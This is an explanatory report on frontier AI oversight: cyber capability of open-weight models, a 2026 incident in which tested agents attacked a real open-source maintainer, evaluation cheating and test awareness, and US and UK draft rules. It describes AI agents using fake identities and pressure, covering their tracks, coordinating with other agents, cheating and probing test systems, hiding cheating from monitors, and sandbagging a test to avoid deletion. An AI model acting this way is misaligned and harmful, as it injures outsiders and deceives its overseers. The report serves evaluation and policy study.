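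*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

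The estimate covers only cyber abilities, and AISI thought it might slightly understate what the open models could do because testers had not tried to maximize their performance. However, the open models had not yet matched the large jumps that AISI measured in Mythos and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure using Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

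The safeguards on DeepSeek's V4-Pro did little to hinder the testers, who easily overcame its occasional refusals. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models.

Repairing a closed model's safeguards may therefore prevent misuse of a given cyber ability for only about half a year before an open model offers a similar ability without safeguards. Hospitals, banks and software companies can still use those months to fix their systems, sometimes with the help of the closed models, though organisations that are slow to install updates will benefit less. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, another strong Chinese model, once its developer had published the weights.

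## The July 2026 incident in UK tests and what test results show

AISI measures a model's cyber abilities by giving it a simulated network to attack. In July 2026, some AI agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had never before seen a model act on its own and deceive people so clearly in the real world. Its investigation raised doubts about how much any test of a model's conduct can prove.

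### How the incident unfolded

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing a new simulated network with an existing one by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the models open internet access so it could measure the most a skilled attacker might achieve with them.

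On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing machine. They soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. Within about an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. A review of the records found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, the earliest on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

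Most of the actions came from a single long attempt by Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model first tried permitted means and failed. It then turned to an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve its code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the messages.

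The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. It conceded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's mistakes contributed to the incident. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, faulty instructions also prohibited the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reported that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. But faulty instructions can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. No agent broke out of AISI's test environment, unlike in OpenAI's incident involving the company Hugging Face.

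### Disclosure and changes to testing

AISI notified those affected, including GitHub, which hosted the project, and then published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It planned an independent review by METR. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and the institute is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It also checks more carefully that models can solve a task by the intended route.

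Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, which was about the need to discuss how to evaluate agents safely. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company later paused some external cyber evaluations and acknowledged that the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident. The pause changes how models are tested, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly attributed a change in a model's training to the incident.

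### Why Mythos 5 kept attacking

AISI and Anthropic shared the records and published separate analyses on 23 October. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection.

During a long task, a model works from a written summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the attack would affect real people or that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise. They let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

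With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers counted preparations as continuing. Because the replays began with an attack already under way, they show how hard it was to make the model stop rather than how often it would start an attack.

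When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the person was part of the simulation, but its reasons did not support that conclusion. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route it had found must be the intended one. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial.

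Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured letting the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack progressed. A second AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned during 25 runs and judged that in 18 of them the new evidence made it less likely that the maintainer was simulated.

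The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish a task. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training records. Such reasoning is a practical problem because developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its reasoning, and the monitor may accept a false but innocent-sounding justification. Anthropic found that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident.

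### Results for other models

When the researchers replayed the incident with other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they acknowledged that it would hurt real people. So did Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

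A larger evaluation used 100 simulated cyber challenges, each starting after several failed attempts at a solution. It measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
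| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might attack where success was easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the model could handle.

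The results also don't show a general improvement over time. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI tested it before OpenAI released it publicly.

### Cheating in capability tests

A model can also break the rules without attacking anyone. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analysed how models behaved in the institute's cyber tests and defined cheating as taking an action outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not their target, or probed the testing software for the answer.

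Every model tried to cheat in some of its tests. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggested to AISI that how a developer trains a model matters as well as how capable the model is.

The measured rates are lower bounds. AISI used an AI monitor to read the record of each run, refined it to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cheating that staff had found by hand. The monitor could still miss cases, particularly since the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable substitute, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

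In one case, staff had accidentally made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI reviews the records behind its published capability results by hand, which slows its testing, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

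### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may then underperform on dangerous tasks or behave better than it would in ordinary use. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

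A government that relies on voluntary testing is especially exposed to this problem because it may have little other evidence about how a model behaves. If the model recognises the test, officials may reassure the public based on behaviour that does not carry over to real use.

Testers have measured awareness in Claude models in several ways, and the numbers do not form a single series:

- **Recognising a test.** In AISI's tests of Opus 4.6, reported by O'Brien, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting what a model says about being tested would therefore have missed most of its awareness.
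- **Letting the recognition affect a choice.** Anthropic examined models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive decision. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, relayed, it found such signs in 32% of audit records for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.
- **Suspecting a test of conduct.** In the large AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 2% of runs. When asked about the purpose afterwards, it identified one 45% of the time. Anthropic's more recent models showed much more awareness on both measures.

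A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, which Anthropic encourages its models to do, so recognising a test does not mean that a model is faking good behaviour. But as models recognise tests more often, testers have fewer of the cases they most want to study, in which a model appears not to suspect anything. Monitoring models in use could make up for weaker tests, but monitoring is also getting harder. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from pre-release testing that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening.

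Awareness can also inflate attack rates. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs in the large evaluation that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that treats its environment as fake may attack more freely than it would on the real internet, so Astra's 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack there. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommended treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called its real victims simulated.

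### Better training or recognition of the test?

AISI and Anthropic agree that Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI, however, could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Its newer models mostly refused on the grounds that an attack was harmful or outside their task, as they should if the training worked. But a model that recognised its conduct was being tested might give the same reasons. AISI's researchers thought that greater awareness of being tested might partly explain why Opus 5.5 did not attack.

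Mythos 5.1's behavior varied widely with the test setting. It attacked in 0.3% of runs in AISI's large evaluation, but in the replays it frequently continued an attack already under way. In Anthropic's own simulations, eWeek reported, it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. These tests measured different things, so the rates are not directly comparable. Together, they suggest a real improvement over Mythos 5, but a smaller one than AISI's large evaluation alone would imply.

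An experiment could better separate the two explanations. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can weaken the activity associated with recognising a test, then run the same test again. If Opus 5.5 still never attacked, that would support Anthropic's explanation. If it began attacking at anything like Mythos 5's rate, recognition of the test would be the better explanation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, so there is reason to expect some effect. Researchers would also need to repeat the test after unrelated changes of similar size, to check whether any interference with the model makes it behave worse.

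Anthropic can run this experiment because it has the weights. Government testers often lack this depth of access and would need the developer's permission to get it. Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside testers need such access to counter awareness that models do not express in their written reasoning, and noted that testers had already used the technique on Mythos Preview. cheema complained that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had published how often awareness affected a choice but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

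Training records would also help by showing what Anthropic changed between Mythos 5 and its successors. More realistic tests could also reduce the problem. OpenAI found signs in only 0.76% of its internal traffic that its models thought they were in a simulation, so tests built from ordinary work might make models less suspicious.

### What a good result supports

A government can conclude from a good result that a particular version of a model rarely misbehaved in the situations tested, under the safeguard settings used. Test results can also help officials see whether one model behaves worse than another in the same test and decide where to look next.

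A test result does not establish that the model will behave the same way when it sees no sign of a test. UK AISI acknowledged this limit in an earlier study of whether models would sabotage safety research. It found no unprompted sabotage, but said that its methods were still developing and that models were increasingly aware of being evaluated.

The test also had too few runs to rule out rare attempts. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, but if those runs were independent, the true rate in similar situations could still be as high as about 1%. The actual uncertainty is larger because the runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each.

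Tests would probably miss rarer misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records of cyber evaluations in which the company believed its models could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 47,000 records. Anthropic later found a fourth in records that the search had missed. At a rate of one in 47,000, a test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly find nothing.

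In tests of dangerous abilities, a high score is stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety, as long as the model did not cheat. Likewise, an attack observed in a test shows that the model can behave that way, even if it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so elsewhere.

A government that accepts these limits could treat a good result as a reason to permit wider use while keeping independent protections in place. After the July incident, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. He warned that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI now designs its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, however well it behaved in the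 previous test.

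## Draft rules that never took effect in the United States and Britain

AISI could study Mythos 5 only because Anthropic chose to provide it. Since 2023, officials and legislators in Washington, Sacramento and London have also worked on rules that would have left companies less choice. The rule that got furthest, a federal duty to report large training runs, lasted about a year.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

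President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first White House pledges. A president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies to study whether American industry can supply the military.

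The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to be. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

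Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had already conducted in areas such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. It did not require anyone to run tests.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reported that major developers and computing providers had answered. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential, so outsiders do not know which models the companies described or what their tests found. No company is known to have changed a model because of the survey.

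### What the Commerce Department proposed

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the single survey with regular reports. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), the duty would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It covered universities as well as businesses. They would have had to report if they were carrying out either of two activities or planned to within six months:

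- a training run using more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or building a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough connections between its machines.

A developer would have emailed the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would have replied with questions on the subjects the order covered, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A developer that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

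The six-month look-ahead mattered because a company could otherwise have started and finished a large training run between two reports. A cluster at the threshold, working at its theoretical maximum, would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would need about a month.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is a small burden for companies of this size, and the penalties were also small. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply with the Defense Production Act's information demands can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year, and only the prison term seems likely to worry an executive at a leading developer.

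Even if finalized, the rule would have required companies only to send the government reports, not to change their models. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposal set no such standards, did not require testing and gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release. Officials might have used a worrying report to press a company for better safeguards, though they would have needed the company's agreement or another law to get them.

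### How much training would have counted

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the computation. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the training program uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to produce a prediction, and then spends about twice as much work correcting the parameters. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

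training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) trained on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13), the result is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold. The draft counted a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations. If developers could have counted the pair as one, the same run would have come to about 5 × 10^25 and fallen below the threshold.

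Applying the formula to two real models from 2024 shows how high the threshold was:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | 102% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |

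DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for any one token, so training it takes much less computing power than its size suggests. The rule would not have covered DeepSeek, a Chinese company training in China, but an American developer could have used the same design and stayed far below the threshold.

The measure also leaves out what developers do after the main training run. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which was much better at mathematics and programming, with comparatively little extra computation. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model reason for longer before it answers, and neither necessarily involves a large training run. Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale, so Biden's order had set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Commerce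 planned to cover those in a separate survey.

Computation still has one advantage over direct measures of danger, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. Though crude, it was probably the better measure for a rule meant to tell officials about large projects early, but it would have been a poor way to decide which models were safe to release.

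### The case against the reporting rule

Opponents' best argument was legal. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that the president's powers under the Defense Production Act depend on the act's definition of "national defense", which covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activity. A company training a chatbot for office workers does not obviously fall within that definition. If the government can demand regular reports from that company because the military might one day use its product, it could demand them from almost any industry.

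The bureau replied in its proposal that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the government needed to know whether the most capable models were reliable enough for such uses and whether it should encourage the development of more of them. This was an odd justification for what most people regarded as a safety measure, but it followed from the choice of statute. The bureau had long used the same power to survey industries, but a permanent reporting duty went further than a survey, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. No court appears to have ruled on whether the statute allowed such a duty.

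The reports also raised a security concern, because one office would have held the training plans and defences of every leading American developer. A spy who stole the reports could have used them to choose further targets. The bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

Some supporters thought the proposal should collect information from more people. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could also report. Under the draft, officials would have depended on each company's own description of its tests, and an employee who thought the description misleading would have had no way to report this to the bureau.

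### How the reporting rule ended

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later, he told officials to review everything done under it and undo whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. His order of June 2026 relies on voluntary access, though some of its tasks are similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

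The proposal's formal status is unclear. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of Commerce's regulatory agenda in 2026, does not include it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. This omission is weak evidence, because the summary covers only rules affecting trade. In practice the proposal is dead, since the order that required it no longer exists. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a later president could try again as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

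A change of government stopped this rule. Industry complaints and rivalry with China influenced the new administration's thinking, but a Democratic victory would probably have led to a final rule of some kind. The revocation in January 2025 came shortly before the rule would probably have begun to produce information. Commerce had noted in 2024 that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but by outside estimates xAI's Grok 3 went well past it in February 2025.

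### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

Biden's order also directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming. NIST's US AI Safety Institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before Trump took office. The drafts advised developers to predict, before building a model, how people might misuse it, decide in advance how much risk they would accept, protect the weights, and release the model only once they had the risk under control. A developer that followed this advice might well have changed its safeguards or postponed a release. But the guidance would have been voluntary even in final form, and it resembled what 16 companies had already promised at Seoul.

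Developers of open-weight models had the strongest objection. They cannot monitor how people use their models or withdraw access, but much of the first draft assumed that developers could do both. Critics also argued that a developer should be responsible only for the danger its model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or a competitor's model. The second draft partly addressed both points by giving more attention to open models and to this added risk.

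NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The new administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and shifted its priorities toward national security and competition with China. The change of government seems to have been decisive here too, since the second draft had answered some of the main objections before work on it stopped.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have regulated the models themselves far more heavily. The California legislature passed the bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them.

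Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developers would also have had to hire independent auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

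OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Their most practical objection was that there was no agreed way to measure an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, so a developer might take every precaution it could think of and still lose in court. Academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University feared that companies might stop releasing open-weight models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. OpenAI argued that national security was a matter for Congress. Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, answered that the bill affected only the richest developers and mostly required what they had already promised to do. Wiener had narrowed the bill over the summer, limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and Anthropic then judged that its benefits probably outweighed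 its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation based on evidence of how AI systems were developing.

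A rule can still be worth having if it misses some dangerous models, as Newsom correctly said this one did, and he did not propose to regulate the smaller models instead. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that the industry's opposition mattered at least as much as the threshold. There were still real grounds for the dispute over evidence, because in 2024 even the companies' own tests showed little sign that models could cause the harms in the bill.

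### Britain's promised frontier AI bill

In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put off legislation until it understood the risks better. Labour promised in its manifesto that June to introduce binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the King's Speech in July repeated the aim but included no bill to achieve it. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI more independent of ministers.

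Kyle's proposal was modest because it would have given AISI a right to the access that companies had mostly agreed to give it. The bill's effect on models would have depended on whether it also required companies to act on AISI's findings, and the government does not appear to have published a draft that shows whether it did.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. These reports relied partly on unnamed officials, but they fit the government's conduct in those months, when it declined to sign the Paris declaration and sought American investment.

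The best argument against a British law was that AISI could lose the goodwill it already had with the companies. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 in autumn 2026 weakened that argument, but a law might not have settled the dispute either, because Anthropic's duties in Britain would have conflicted with a request from the US government.

Competition for investment and the relationship with Washington did most to stop the bill. The Conservatives had waited mainly because of disagreement about the evidence, which played a smaller part in Labour's delays. In October 2026 the government tabled a clause on inspecting foreign AI companies, which could provide some of the missing powers if Parliament passes it.

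### The Senate bill blocked in September 2026

By September 2026 American legislators had more evidence of danger than Newsom had in 2024. AI agents had broken into real systems during tests. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) listed US and Australian government websites among those that OpenAI's models had accessed or probed. On 16 September a coalition led by groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

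Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass such a law on 29 September. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. The standards could have forced developers to change their safeguards, and the access rule would have made them wait at least 45 days between finishing a model and selling it.

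An earlier Warner bill, from July (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also have defined frontier models by their abilities instead of computation. It covered any model that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition would include small but dangerous models, though someone would have to test a model, or guess, to tell whether the law applied.

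Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate therefore never voted, and the result does not show what a majority wanted. Earlier that month, another senator's objection had stopped a Republican proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

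Cruz did not deny the danger, but he argued that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. His point about haste had some force. The bill did not yet have a number, and Warner was asking the Senate to pass it without debating amendments, which is too little scrutiny for a board that can set standards for a whole industry.

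The argument that delay would help China catch up is strongest if the delay uses up a large part of the American lead. AISI put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so 45 days would be about a fifth to over a third of that gap. But the bill would have delayed only the release. In those weeks, developers could have kept using the model internally, training its successor and finishing their safeguards. Anthropic later chose to hold back a release for six weeks, almost as long.

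Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Some Republicans, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, also wanted mandatory testing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate draft under negotiation that would give developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. That trade was hard to accept for groups like those in the coalition, which wanted Congress to let states go further.

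Cruz had been negotiating his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On the morning of Warner's attempt, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November election. Partisan disagreement over state laws and the board's powers did more to stop Warner's bill than any dispute over whether the risks were real. The White House had also given Republicans an alternative. Hours after Cruz objected, it released an accord in which the companies promised to police themselves.

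## US testing agreements and the 2026 executive order

Warner's bill would have given the US government a right to examine frontier models before their release. Without such a law, officials depend on agreements that developers choose to sign. The US AI Safety Institute, then less than a year old, announced the first two on 29 August 2024, which were memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had grown out of Biden's 2023 executive order, and its task was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI (NIST, 2024).

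### The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic

According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reported that it would have access both before and after release. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*, the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

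Neither the institute nor the companies appear to have published the text of the memoranda, so outsiders can't tell how long before a release the institute would get a model, or whether it could ask for a version without safeguards. Jackson said the memoranda were not legally binding.

The agreements led to testing fairly quickly. By December, the American and British institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

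### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted his promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that, a week before the renaming, he had described the centre as a place to find out whether a model was safe, adding that "we're not going to regulate it".

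CAISI's work changed less than the rhetoric, and it still signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models. Its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The list omits loss of human control over a model, which ministers at Seoul had treated as a severe risk, though the words "such as" mean it could still be covered. CAISI now also emphasizes comparing American models with those of rival countries, looking for back doors in foreign systems, and resisting what it considers unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

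The centre has since changed its name again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and NIST now calls the centre CAISSI. NIST uses the new name in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It is asking for comments on the draft by 22 February 2027.

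### Later signatories and the pressure on Meta

For almost two years, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with announced testing agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. In April, Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organisations.

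Meta was now notably missing from the testing agreements. On 24 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing the company to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. It is unclear whether Meta signed, but it attended a White House briefing on model reviews in August and joined the September accord.

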